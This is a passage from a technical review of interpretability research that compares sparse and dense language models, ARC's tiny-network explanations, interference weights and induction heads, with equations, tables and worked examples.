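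They rule out making an interpretable frontier system this way because of the same ratio. With a fixed budget, a developer could train either a dense model or a sparse model only as capable as a dense one costing 100 to 1,000 times less. The sparse model will be well behind as long as other developers spend similar budgets on dense models. Larger budgets don't change this, because developers can spend them on dense models too.

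### From GPT-1 to GPT-3, and the doubts about it

Gao argues for continuing anyway in the essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which gives a personal view, not OpenAI's. Gao suggests that developing better measures of interpretability and steadily improving scores on them could lead to an interpretable GPT-1. Studying that model would teach researchers a lot about how to build an interpretable GPT-2. They might find patterns that recur inside networks and use them to design more efficient methods. On this view, the current method can be useful even if it never scales, because it makes few assumptions about what researchers will find.

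The essay treats an interpretable GPT-1 as a goal not yet reached. The existing sparse models may approach GPT-1's capability, but a neuron or connection picked at random will usually be much harder to understand than those in the chosen circuits. The press remark is only about capability. It doesn't show that OpenAI has made GPT-1 transparent, because the models have never been compared and most of the sparse network remains unexplained.

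Compute is a minor obstacle to this first step. GPT-1 trained for a month on 8 GPUs. Applying the same ratio of 100 to 1,000 gives a month on 800 to 8,000 2018-era GPUs, and modern chips are far faster. If researchers can't yet build an interpretable GPT-1, the likelier reason is that they don't know how to make a network of that capability readable throughout.

GPT-3 is a much larger step. Gao and colleagues hope that transformers of different sizes, both sparse and dense, share common circuit patterns. If they do, researchers could use a readable model at GPT-3's level to learn what to look for in frontier systems, even though its weights would be different. Gao and colleagues call such shared patterns plausible but have not established that they exist. They also think the model could help develop a general theory of cognition.

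Elisenda Grigsby, a mathematician at Boston College who did not take part in the research, told MIT Technology Review that she doubted the technique would scale to larger models that must handle a variety of harder tasks. The variety may matter as much as the size, since OpenAI's models learned a single programming language from unusually regular text, while even GPT-1 had to learn from thousands of books. One of the sparse model's aids, a dense table of token pairs, would also become unwieldy. It has about 4 million entries for a vocabulary of 2,048, but would have 1.6 billion for GPT-1's vocabulary, roughly 14 times the number of parameters in GPT-1.

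Gao and colleagues raise a more basic worry, that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. In that case, a larger sparse model's circuits could be perfectly accurate but too complicated for anyone to understand, and more efficient training or better pruning would not help.

### Models trained since

The follow-up work has mostly used small models. One replication of OpenAI's training procedure, asher577's *no_topk*, has two layers and was trained on 1 billion tokens of simple stories, whereas OpenAI prepared 35 billion tokens of Python. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested existing models, including Drori's and OpenAI's, rather than training a larger one.

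Limiting how many neurons are active takes less compute than limiting how many connections exist. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on short children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active for any token. To measure how readable the neurons were, they had a language model describe what activated each one and then use the description to predict its activity on new text. The predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing.

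That dense model was an eighth as wide in its neuron layers, so the readable version needed eight times as many neurons to predict equally well. This is a much smaller penalty than OpenAI's, though a count of neurons is not a measure of computing cost. Korznikov and colleagues also trained 35 models to see how the two settings trade off, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

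Here L is the loss, M is the width of the neuron layers relative to the residual stream, and K is the number of neurons allowed to be active. Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss slightly, and making the layers about 2.3 times as wide brings it back down. The researchers see this as a path toward larger interpretable models, but they fitted the formula only to five-layer networks trained on children's stories.

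Korznikov and colleagues' method is less demanding than OpenAI's, but it also achieves less. Each active neuron can still read from and write to every channel of the residual stream, so the dense connections that OpenAI's method removes remain. They also looked for circuits one prompt at a time, whereas OpenAI's circuits had to work across every example of a task. In 14 of 15 further examples, they found a set of at most 50 neurons that could reproduce the model's prediction, but a circuit that explains one prompt may not explain another.

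## Carrying findings from the sparse model to ordinary models

The language models people use are dense, so the circuits in OpenAI's sparse models matter mainly as clues to how dense models work. They are good clues only if the two kinds of model compute in similar ways. The models may not, because sparse training limits the number of connections and so favours mechanisms that need few of them. A dense network has no such limit and might close a string by combining hundreds of weak signals. In that case, even a perfect account of the sparse model's string-closing circuit would not explain a dense model that closes strings equally well.

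### Similar predictions and a shared mistake

Two models can have the same average loss but very different strengths, for example if one is better at predicting variable names and the other at punctuation. Gao and colleagues compared the losses of sparse and dense models on individual tokens and found that they were strongly correlated, about as strongly as the losses of two dense models trained with different random seeds.

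This makes it unlikely that the sparse model predicts in an unusual way, but it is weak evidence about mechanism. Much of a token's difficulty comes from the text itself. The colon after `else` is easy for almost any model of Python, and the name of a new variable is hard for all of them. The comparison also doesn't measure how the models distribute the remaining probability. Two models that each give the right token a probability of 0.3 have the same loss, even if they favour different wrong answers. And two dense models with different seeds may not share mechanisms either, so matching their correlation is a weak test of shared mechanisms.

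The sparse model's bracket-counting circuit averages over the text so far, so it fails on long nested lists. Gao and colleagues found this weakness by studying the circuit. The finding carries over to dense models of similar capability, which make the same mistake, so sparse training can't be the only cause of the error.

A dense model could still fail on long nested lists for a different reason. Such lists may be rare in its training data, or its attention may pick out the right bracket in a short list but spread too thinly in a long one. If it does average, it should contain a depth signal that shrinks as the text grows. A stray opening bracket in a comment should also make it more likely to write two closing brackets, as happens with the sparse model. Gao and colleagues report that the failure on long lists transfers to dense models, but they do not report the same for the misleading comment.

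### How a bridge connects two models

Bridges are a more direct way to compare the two kinds of model. Gao and colleagues train a new sparse model to match an already trained dense model stage by stage. Each layer of a transformer has two sublayers, one of attention heads and one of neurons, and a bridge sits before each sublayer. Each bridge has an encoder that translates the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's, and a decoder that translates back. Both apply a linear map, in which every output is a weighted sum of the inputs, and the encoder then sets all but its largest outputs to zero.

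A bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder whose features are the channels of the sparse model's residual stream. Its advantage over an ordinary sparse autoencoder is that researchers can also use the sparse model's few weights to trace how features at one stage produce those at the next.

Training combines the usual next-token loss with three further terms. The first is a matching loss:

Σᵢ [NMSE(fᵢ(dᵢ), sᵢ) + NMSE(gᵢ(sᵢ), dᵢ)]

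Here dᵢ and sᵢ are the dense and sparse residual streams before sublayer i, fᵢ is the encoder and gᵢ is the decoder. NMSE is the squared error normalized by the size of the bridge's target activations.

A small matching error can still do damage if it falls on something that later layers need. The other two terms address this with mixed forward passes, in which one model begins the computation and the other finishes it:

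1. The dense model runs up to some sublayer, the encoder translates its activations, and the sparse model runs from there to the end.
2. The sparse model runs first, the decoder translates, and the dense model finishes.

Either way, training penalises any difference between the resulting next-token probabilities and those of the dense model alone. A 4-layer model has eight sublayers, each of which can come from either model, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations. Gao and colleagues would ideally train on all of them, but they use only those that switch models once.

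The bridges match the models only at the boundaries between sublayers. Inside a sublayer, the dense model may use hundreds of neurons where the sparse one uses two. A good match means that both models have the same information available at the same stage, but not necessarily that they compute it the same way.

### Steering a dense model through a bridge

Gao and colleagues then tested whether a readable node in the sparse model corresponds to something the dense model uses. They pruned the sparse model to find its circuit for a task and chose by hand a node that was important to the task and seemed to have a clear meaning. They translated a change in that node into a change in the dense model's activations:

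change = strength × (a′ − a) × r

Here a is the node's activation on the actual text, and a′ is its activation on a matching text with the opposite answer. The list r contains the decoder's weights for that node, rescaled to suit the dense model. The strength runs from 0 to 1. As an invented example, suppose the node's activation is +2 after a double quote and −2 after a single quote. If the actual text has a double quote, the change at full strength is −4 times r.

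The first experiment used a 4-layer dense model and a 4-layer sparse model whose string-closing circuit resembled the one described earlier. The researchers gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quote, then steered the dense model with the sparse model's quote-type channel, taken at the input to the last attention layer. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply.

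The second experiment used another sparse model bridged to the same dense model. In Python, `while True` is followed by a colon, but `return True` ends the line. One channel in the sparse model is strongly negative throughout lines that begin with `if`, `while` or `except`, which end in a colon. The researchers shifted this channel towards its value for `while True` on code ending in `return True`. The dense model became more likely to produce a colon, but the effect was weaker than in the quotation experiment. Gao and colleagues interpret this as a partial edit of what the dense model represents about the line.

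Both experiments change the dense model's behaviour, so they are better evidence than correlated losses. But the decoder was trained to produce activations from which the dense model can finish correctly, so some control over the output is expected. Both experiments also made their changes in the last layer, close to the output. A harder test would change an early layer and check whether later layers respond as the sparse circuit predicts.

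A circuit must also describe the sparse model correctly before a bridge can make it informative about the dense one. Drori found that pruning sometimes produces circuits that the sparse model does not use. Drori's published code can train bridges, but the accompanying article reports no results from them.

### Explaining one kind of behaviour

Building a sparse counterpart to an entire frontier system would be prohibitively expensive, so Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model on one narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception, refusal or goal-seeking. This would not explain the whole system, but it might support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

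To study refusal, researchers might collect requests that a system refuses and similar ones that it answers, then train the sparse model and its bridges on both sets. They could prune the sparse model to find the parts that distinguish the two sets, then check the result by steering the original system.

Even a narrow set of texts may involve a great deal of computation. A system may need to understand chemistry to decide whether to refuse a chemistry question, and the sparse model would have to reproduce enough of that understanding to match the system's activations. A sparse model trained on known examples of deception could also match the system on all of them but miss a mechanism that operates only in other situations, which would be a serious gap in a safety case. The bridges built so far connect small models of Python code, which are too weak to test the proposal on any of these behaviours.

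### Why dense weights are hard to read directly

Reading a dense model's weights directly would remove the need for a sparse counterpart. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also ran their single-weight test on Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model with about 70 million parameters that was trained on varied text. In this test, a short Python function must predict where a weight matters.

| Model | Weights that passed one check on new text | Weights that passed reliably across ten samples |
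|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Most of Pythia's apparent successes depended on which text the researchers used. Only 47% of the variation in scores between its weights persisted across text samples, compared with roughly 85% to 90% in the sparse models. Changing the language model that wrote the functions shifted the percentages by up to 30 points but did not change the ranking of the four models. The scores apply to raw weights, so a dense model might still be readable after its weights are rewritten in some way.

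Interference is one reason raw weights are misleading. When a model packs many concepts into a small residual stream, a large weight can join two concepts that never occur together. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* rewrites the 2.9 million parameters of a one-layer transformer as about 331 million "virtual weights", each a direct connection between two readable units. The largest virtual weight on the direct path from the token "IN" to the output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01. But the helpful virtual weights still outnumbered the original parameters, so removing interference did not make the model small enough to read.

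To study how a dense layer mixes sparse features, Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer with an eighth as many neurons to imitate one layer of their readable model. Each sparse neuron was associated mainly with about 20 dense neurons, while each dense neuron drew mainly on about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron combined four unrelated patterns, including body parts after "own" and verbs after "they".

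A dense layer can therefore carry out a sparse computation in compressed form, as the superposition hypothesis proposes. But this layer learned only to copy a sparse one, and a dense model trained on text might never develop the same features.

The readable model can also be used to test methods that people apply to dense models, because its correct features are known. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of the original sparse layer, and a transcoder, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input. They gave both methods the correct number of features and scored how closely the learned features matched the directions in which the real neurons write, where 1 is a perfect match. The transcoder averaged 0.71 and the sparse autoencoder 0.47. This is a reason for caution about sparse autoencoders, although the ranking might differ in a larger model.

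### Making existing models sparser

Other researchers have tried to find or create sparse structure in existing models. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) replace a dense weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices, W ≈ AB. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few channels and writes to a few others. For a fixed number of nonzero entries, the method looks for the A and B that minimise the average of ‖hW − hAB‖², where h is an activation from the model running on real text, so the replacement is most accurate on the inputs the model usually receives.

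Yan and colleagues applied this to single matrices in models as large as Qwen3.5-27B. The circuits needed fewer connections than those from a transcoder with nearly the same language-modelling loss. But a circuit within one matrix covers only one step in a long computation.

They replaced every attention and neuron-layer matrix at once only in GPT-2 Small, the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The errors accumulated and the loss reached 3.90, but further training of the nonzero values brought it down to 3.44. A sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights, 26.77 million, reached 3.45 but needed about 140 times as much text as the further training, not counting the text OpenAI used to train GPT-2. About 68% of the entries in the replacement matrices were zero, compared with 99.9% of the weights in OpenAI's sparsest models. The further training trained the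 model to predict text rather than to imitate GPT-2, so the new model may compute some things differently from the original.

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, made attention sparse and left the weights dense. Ordinary attention links each position in a text to every earlier one, at least weakly. They gave each link a switch and trained existing models to turn off as many links as possible while keeping the loss close to its original value. OLMo-7B kept only 0.44% of its links, with a target loss of 2.29 compared with an original loss of 2.25. Circuits for simple tasks had up to 100 times fewer edges. But these edges join whole attention heads and neuron layers, so the computation inside each component can be as tangled as before.

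*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) is the closest counterpart to the proposal to study one behaviour at a time. Its method repeatedly removes the connections least important to one task and trains a small add-on so that the remaining connections reproduce the original model's outputs. It undoes any step that lowers accuracy on the task too much or makes the model noticeably worse at predicting other text. Senthil Kumar tested four tasks on eight models with up to 4 billion parameters. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the circuits were smaller than those the best standard method found in the unmodified model, by a factor of 8.1 on average.

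The add-on changes the model, so the small circuit might explain only the modified version. Senthil Kumar checked this by using the circuits to predict the original model's mistakes. These circuits predicted the mistakes better than equally large circuits from the unmodified model in 10 of the 11 cases where a comparison was possible. Each of the four tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, has one correct next token and a matching prompt with a different answer. Deception and goal-seeking would be much harder to put in that form.

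## Models of a few hundred parameters that are still not understood

The methods described so far explain parts of a network, usually one behaviour at a time. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, wants to explain whole networks, but so far it has managed this only for ones with a few dozen parameters. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, each of which ARC trained on a simple task with an exact right answer. ARC's researchers think they more or less fully understand one with 32 parameters. The next largest one they studied closely has 432 parameters, and despite substantial effort they do not yet fully understand it.

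### Finding the second-largest number

ARC has spent by far the most time on networks that take a list of numbers and give the position of the second-largest. For the list 4, 9, 7, the answer is position 3. A programmer could do this in a line or two of code.

These networks are recurrent: they take in the list one number at a time and carry a short memory forward. The memory h holds one value per neuron and starts at zero. Each new number x updates it:

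h(new) = ReLU(A·h(old) + B·x)

Here A is a table of weights between neurons, and B holds one weight per neuron for the incoming number. After the last number, the network multiplies its memory by another table, C, which gives a score for each position in the list. The position with the highest score is the answer. For a list of n numbers, a network with d neurons therefore has d² + d + nd parameters.

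| Neurons | Numbers in the list | Parameters | Accuracy on random lists | ARC's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Full |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less full |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Partial |

ARC's researchers also built a perfect version of the smallest network by hand, using only weights of +1 and −1. Given the list 3, 5, it works as follows:

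1. The first number gives the two neurons totals of 3 and −3. ReLU turns the negative one into zero, so the memory is (3, 0).
2. At the second number, the first neuron computes −3 + 0 + 5 = 2 and the second computes 3 − 0 − 5 = −2. The memory is now (2, 0).
3. The score for position 1 is the first neuron minus the second, which is 2. The score for position 2 is the reverse, −2. The network picks position 1, which is right because 3 is the smaller of the two numbers.

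The trained network has the same pattern of positive and negative weights, but the values are less tidy, so it is harder to explain why the network is still almost always right.

### What ARC counts as an explanation

Hilton defines an explanation of a network as an estimate of its performance deduced from its structure. ARC calls this a mechanistic estimate. The usual alternative is sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs and counting the mistakes. *ARC progress update* explains the difference with a network that gives the same output on a hundred test inputs. Sampling would suggest that it gives that output on all other inputs too, but a mechanistic estimate can't be based on that pattern without a reason in the network's structure.

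Some mechanistic estimates are poor, such as estimating that a network choosing between ten positions is 10% accurate without looking at its weights. ARC therefore judges an estimate partly by its error for a given amount of computation, with sampling as the standard to match. Sampling is hard to match on a small network. A computer can run the 432-parameter network on ten thousand random lists almost instantly, which would typically give its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. Because a single estimate could also be close by luck, ARC adds noise to the weights and averages the squared error over many altered versions of the network.

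Sampling is a poor way to estimate the probability of rare events, which is why ARC wants an alternative. Suppose a failure happens only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of failure is 10⁻¹⁸, so it would take about 10¹⁸ runs to observe one. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately from a few million runs and multiply the results.

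The 10-parameter network meets the standard easily. ReLU either passes a value on or replaces it with zero, so the network is linear within each of six regions of possible inputs. In every region, the difference between its two scores has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the two input numbers and both coefficients are positive. In four regions, the network is right because the correct coefficient is the larger one. In the other two, the coefficients have to be almost equal, and they agree to about 1 part in 2,048. Hilton deduces from this an error rate of about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Measuring that rate by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

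### Counting surprise

ARC's other test, surprise accounting, is meant to show when an explanation is complete. It measures in bits how much luck an explanation leaves unexplained, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin toss:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* applies this to a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. The circuit has eight true-or-false inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations. Its top and bottom halves receive the same inputs, and a final gate combines their results.

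| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, how the NOT gates in the two halves correspond | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 TRUE outputs takes one bit to specify, like the result of a fair coin toss. Noticing that the final gate is an OR reduces this to log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits per output, because an OR gate gives TRUE for three of its four possible inputs. The pattern of NOT gates barely helps by itself, but together with the pattern of AND and OR gates, it means that the bottom half of the circuit always gives the opposite of the top half. One of the two must be TRUE, so the final OR always gives TRUE.

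We know the example's bottom half was made by negating a random top half, so there is almost certainly no further pattern to find. With a trained network, nobody knows whether more patterns remain, so ARC compares the total surprise with the amount of optimization used to select the network, both measured in bits, and counts an explanation as full understanding if the two match.

For the 10-parameter network, the total is about 40 bits. Checking the signs of the weights and the sizes of four of them accounts for 14 bits, and finding which coefficient is larger in four regions adds 4. In each of the other two regions, the coefficients are nearly equal, which adds 11 bits because a match to 1 part in 2,048 is as unlikely as guessing 11 coin flips in a row. Hilton thinks training plausibly supplied about that much optimization, because it probably had to push the nearly equal coefficients together.

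That last step is a judgment rather than a measurement. The bit counts also depend on which options one considered possible beforehand. Specifying the OR gate takes one bit only if AND and OR were the only options and equally likely.

### From 32 parameters to 432

Checking regions one by one works for two neurons and two numbers, but the number of regions grows exponentially as the list gets longer. For the 32-parameter network, ARC's researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the work. The hand-built two-neuron network illustrates this with an exact symmetry. Reversing the sign of both inputs swaps the two neurons, so analyzing half the inputs also covers the other half.

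ARC produced two estimates of the 32-parameter network's accuracy, using different symmetries and amounts of computation. Both are roughly as efficient as sampling. *AlgZoo* expresses less confidence that this amounts to full understanding than it does for the 10-parameter network. The analysis did let the researchers build a network of this kind by hand with 99.99% accuracy, compared with 98.5% for the trained network.

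The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons and ten steps. Each neuron can be on or off at each step, which allows up to 2¹⁶⁰ patterns. Most of these can't occur, but far too many remain to check. The researchers looked instead for neurons with a recognisable function, and found a pair, neurons 2 and 4, that together keep track of the largest number so far. Neuron 2 holds the maximum before the latest number, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. With idealized weights, the list 4, 9, 7 gives:

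| Latest number | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum (largest so far) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Three more neurons compare the latest number with a running maximum. Two of these maximums leave out one recent number, which is useful for this task. In the list 4, 9, 7, the maximum stays at 9 without the 4 or the 7, but falls to 7 without the 9. The omission that changes the maximum identifies the largest number, and the new maximum is the second-largest.

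ARC's researchers used this idea to build a network by hand that computes all ten of these maximums and is right 99% of the time. But it needs 22 neurons and the trained network has 16, so the trained network must do at least part of the task differently. Most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have dense connections that are hard to separate. The descriptions of the first five are approximate, and the errors grow as the neurons get more complicated. The researchers have not been able to use what they know to estimate the trained network's accuracy.

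Outsiders have also tried to explain these models. In the comments on *AlgZoo*, one reader described four neurons in terms of the largest number so far, the second-largest so far and how long ago the largest appeared. The description accounted for 99.2% of the variation in their activations, but the reader had not examined ten of the others. Keane found that the network became 100% accurate when every number except the two largest was set to zero, so its mistakes come from the other eight numbers. Removing almost any neuron did serious damage. Someone replied, asking Keane to turn the analysis into an estimate of accuracy, which would mean deducing the patterns from the weights instead of observing them.

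Unlike with language models, researchers know the correct output for every input to these networks. They can tell exactly when a network is wrong and compare it with a solution built by hand. But they may still not know how the network does the task, or even whether it learned the task. *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges* describes a puzzle in which contestants had to recover the function that a small transformer had been trained to compute. The solvers worked out how the network labelled its inputs, and argued that it had never learned the intended function.

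Size alone does not explain why a 432-parameter model is so hard to understand. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports estimates that beat sampling on untrained networks with about 328,000 random weights, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the computation. ARC's method treats the activations in each layer as close to a bell curve and tracks small departures from it. Training can create more complicated departures that matter a great deal, which the method does not track. ARC's 2026 contest to improve such estimates also used random networks. AIcrowd, its co-organizer, calls doing the same for trained networks "remarkably hard".

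### Whether full understanding has to start small

Hilton argues that fully understanding a model with a few hundred parameters probably has to become quite easy before anyone can fully understand one with billions. GPT-3 has about 400 million times as many parameters as the network that ARC could not fully understand. Large language models can also find the second-largest number in a short list, so a full account of one would have to explain how. Hilton thinks researchers have put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models, compared with partly understanding extremely complex ones. The release of AlgZoo contributed to a wider dispute over whether interpretability should aim for full understanding.

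The argument is more convincing about methods than about mechanisms. A language model has many more neurons, so it may find the second-largest number in a way that is easier to follow. OpenAI's sparse models became easier to understand as they got wider, while a network with 16 neurons has none to spare. But a method that can't fully explain 16 neurons on a task this simple is unlikely to explain all of GPT-3.

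ARC's standard is also much stricter than the ones in earlier sections. Gao and colleagues measured their circuits' performance by running them, whereas ARC would want to deduce it from the weights. A person could therefore understand a network fairly well and still fail ARC's test. An explanation could also pass the test without anyone understanding it. According to *ARC progress update*, a full explanation of a large network could be as big as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would use the explanation to make estimates, so nobody would need to read it. ARC's failure on the 432-parameter network is thus strong evidence against full understanding of large models any time soon, but weak evidence against partial explanations that are good enough for a particular purpose.

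Understanding a small model also might not reveal much about a large one. A one-layer transformer with about 21 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories, writes mostly grammatical English but loses track of events, so that a girl who has gone for a walk is suddenly flying. Much of its skill could come from memorizing which words tend to follow others. A complete account of the model might then be a very long list of word patterns, which would not explain how GPT-4 follows an argument over several pages.

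One reply is that GPT-4 may also be a huge collection of such patterns, in which case the list would be informative. Nobody knows enough about GPT-4 to tell whether it is. A more modest reply is that writing the list would show whether current methods can describe a whole language model, and how long the description has to be.

### Connections that exist by accident

Anthropic's researchers used a one-layer language model to test a way of measuring connections, so it matters less whether the model resembles GPT-4. They were looking for interference weights, which do nothing useful or make predictions worse, such as the link from "IN" to "utions" in the previous section.

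Under the superposition hypothesis, which some researchers dispute, such connections are a side effect of fitting many features into few dimensions. Suppose a model has only two dimensions. A unit for cats writes in the direction (1, 0), and a unit for brackets reads in the direction (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the products gives 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, so the model has a fairly strong connection from cats to brackets that serves no purpose.

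In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) first studied this in a larger version of the toy network from the first section, with 100 features in 20 dimensions instead of five in two. The network's task is to rebuild its input, so the ideal solution connects each feature only to itself. The researchers therefore knew which 100 of the 10,000 possible connections were wanted, and could test whether low-compute methods found them. They could not have run this test on a commercial model, where nobody knows which connections are wanted.

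When Olah and colleagues trained a second network from a different random start, the wanted connections came out similar but the accidental ones did not. In a more complicated version, the two kinds overlapped in size, so ignoring small weights would not separate them. They think interference may be the main obstacle to describing a model's circuits in general, rather than one prompt at a time. They also think safety researchers could probably ignore the accidental weights once they had identified them.

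Anthropic had already suspected interference in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The only evidence was that many pairs of connected features were never active together over millions of tokens, so the connections between them went unused. The direct test is to remove a connection and see whether the model's predictions get better or worse. But Anthropic was already finding tens of millions of features in a model, and even 10 million features have 100 trillion possible connections, far too many to test.

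The one-layer transformer that Transformer Circuits Thread described in August 2026 has about 331 million parameters, including four attention heads and 1,024 neurons. It was trained on English text and computer code. It is small enough for the demanding test to be possible, at least on samples of its connections. It also has direct connections from input tokens to output tokens, and a person can already read the tokens at both ends. If such a connection makes no sense, the cause can't be that a sparse autoencoder or similar tool extracted the wrong features.

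### Effectiveness and helpfulness

The researchers gave connections two scores. Effectiveness measures how much a connection changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse. For a connection of weight w that leads directly to an output token, it is

effectiveness = ½ × w² × average of s²·p(1 − p)

where s is the activation of the unit at the start of the connection and p is the probability the model gives to the output token. A large weight therefore has little effect if it leads to a token that the rest of the model has already ruled out. As an invented example, take two connections from the same input token, so that s is 1 whenever the token appears. One has a weight of 3 and leads to an output token with a probability of 0.00001. The other has a weight of 1 and leads to one with a probability of 0.2. On those texts the smaller weight is nearly 1,800 times as effective.

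Helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when the researchers remove the connection. A negative value means the model predicts better without the connection. This is the more direct test, but it takes a lot of data because most connections help on some tokens and hurt on others. The researchers used about a billion tokens to measure helpfulness for a random sample of 7,765 connections.

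Sorting by effectiveness worked well for the connections from "IN". The harmful connection to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the best one, and the connection to "E", which the model needs to complete "ACETYLCHOLINE", moved up to second place. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, sorting made little difference because the largest weights were already helpful. The connections from a feature for the endings of French and other European words were harder to sort. Its largest weights led to Arabic script, and sorting by effectiveness moved those down the list but left other harmful connections mixed in with the helpful ones.

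Across the whole model, the most effective connections were almost all helpful. In every group of connections, the most effective helpful one scored at least ten times as high as any harmful one. In the random sample, the total benefit from helpful connections was about 13 times the total damage from harmful ones. Interference is therefore fairly mild, and training seems to have kept it away from the connections that matter most.

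About 48% of the sampled connections were helpful on average, though many only slightly, which is why removing interference still left too much to read. Applying the sample's proportions to the whole model gives these rough totals:

| Share of the total benefit to keep | Connections needed | Compared with the model's 2.9 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8 million | About 3 times as many |
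| 99% | 45 million | About 16 times as many |
| All | 158 million | About 54 times as many |

These figures assume that the benefits of separate connections add up, which may not hold when millions are removed at once. In a direct test, the researchers kept only the most effective 15% of connections, and the loss rose by 0.07. When they kept only 1%, about as many connections as the original model has parameters, predictions became much worse.

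The researchers suspect that the problem lies in the units being connected, and that better ways of scoring the connections would make little difference. For example, the model may handle tokens in groups, such as all those that can end a word. One connection between two groups could then replace thousands between individual tokens.

Computing either score for every connection in a frontier system would be impractical. But effectiveness gave results similar to those of measures that need less computation, which Anthropic had already used on larger models. This gives those measures some support, although the comparison covers only one layer, and interference could build up across the many layers of a larger model.

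## Whether circuits found in small models recur in larger ones

In 2022, Anthropic's researchers looked in large models for the induction head, a component they had earlier found and named in small ones.

### Induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. Suppose a text reads "Ada Lovelace wrote that Ada". A good guess for the next token is "Lovelace", because it followed "Ada" before. Two heads in different layers produce this guess:

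1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token onto the token after it. The residual stream at "Lovelace" now records that the previous token was "Ada".
2. At the second "Ada", the induction head's query matches that record, so the head attends to "Lovelace".
3. The head copies "Lovelace" to the end of the text, which raises its probability.

Induction heads work on any tokens, so researchers can detect them by giving a model a random sequence followed by a copy of it. In the copy, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token in the original sequence.

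Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that these heads account for most in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured it as the fall in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. They studied 34 transformers and rated their own evidence, which was weaker for larger models:

| Claim | Small models with attention heads only | Small models with neurons too | Large models |
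|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The causal evidence comes from ablation. When the researchers removed induction heads from small models without neurons, almost all in-context learning disappeared. The test is harder to interpret in models with neurons, because in-context learning could come from heads and neurons working together. The researchers ran no ablations on the full-scale models.

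"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" uses timing as evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning. In models of every size with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. In-context learning jumped in the same period, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. But both changes could have a common cause, such as the model learning to combine the outputs of different layers.

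In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found heads that passed the random-sequence test and also performed more abstract tasks. One helped translate between English, French and German. These examples make it plausible that induction heads do a lot in large models, but they don't show how much. The researchers also warned that larger models have room for mechanisms that don't fit in small ones.

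### Multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) applied methods developed on small models to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They studied how it answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, focusing on how it finds the letter that goes with the right answer rather than how it determines which answer is right.

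On multiple-choice questions answered by letter, the versions of Chinchilla with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters scored 25% and 26%, about the same as guessing, while the largest scored 68%. The 7-billion version reached 32% when the researchers scored it on the text of the answer, so it had some of the knowledge but could not turn it into a letter. The study therefore shows that the methods can work on a large model, but it can't show that a small model's circuit recurs in a larger one, because the small models had no circuit for answering by letter.

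Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads and 80 neuron layers. Of these, 32 heads and 13 neuron layers accounted for 80% of the total positive direct effect on the correct letter. When the researchers copied the activations of these 45 components from one question into another, the model mostly gave the answer to the first question.

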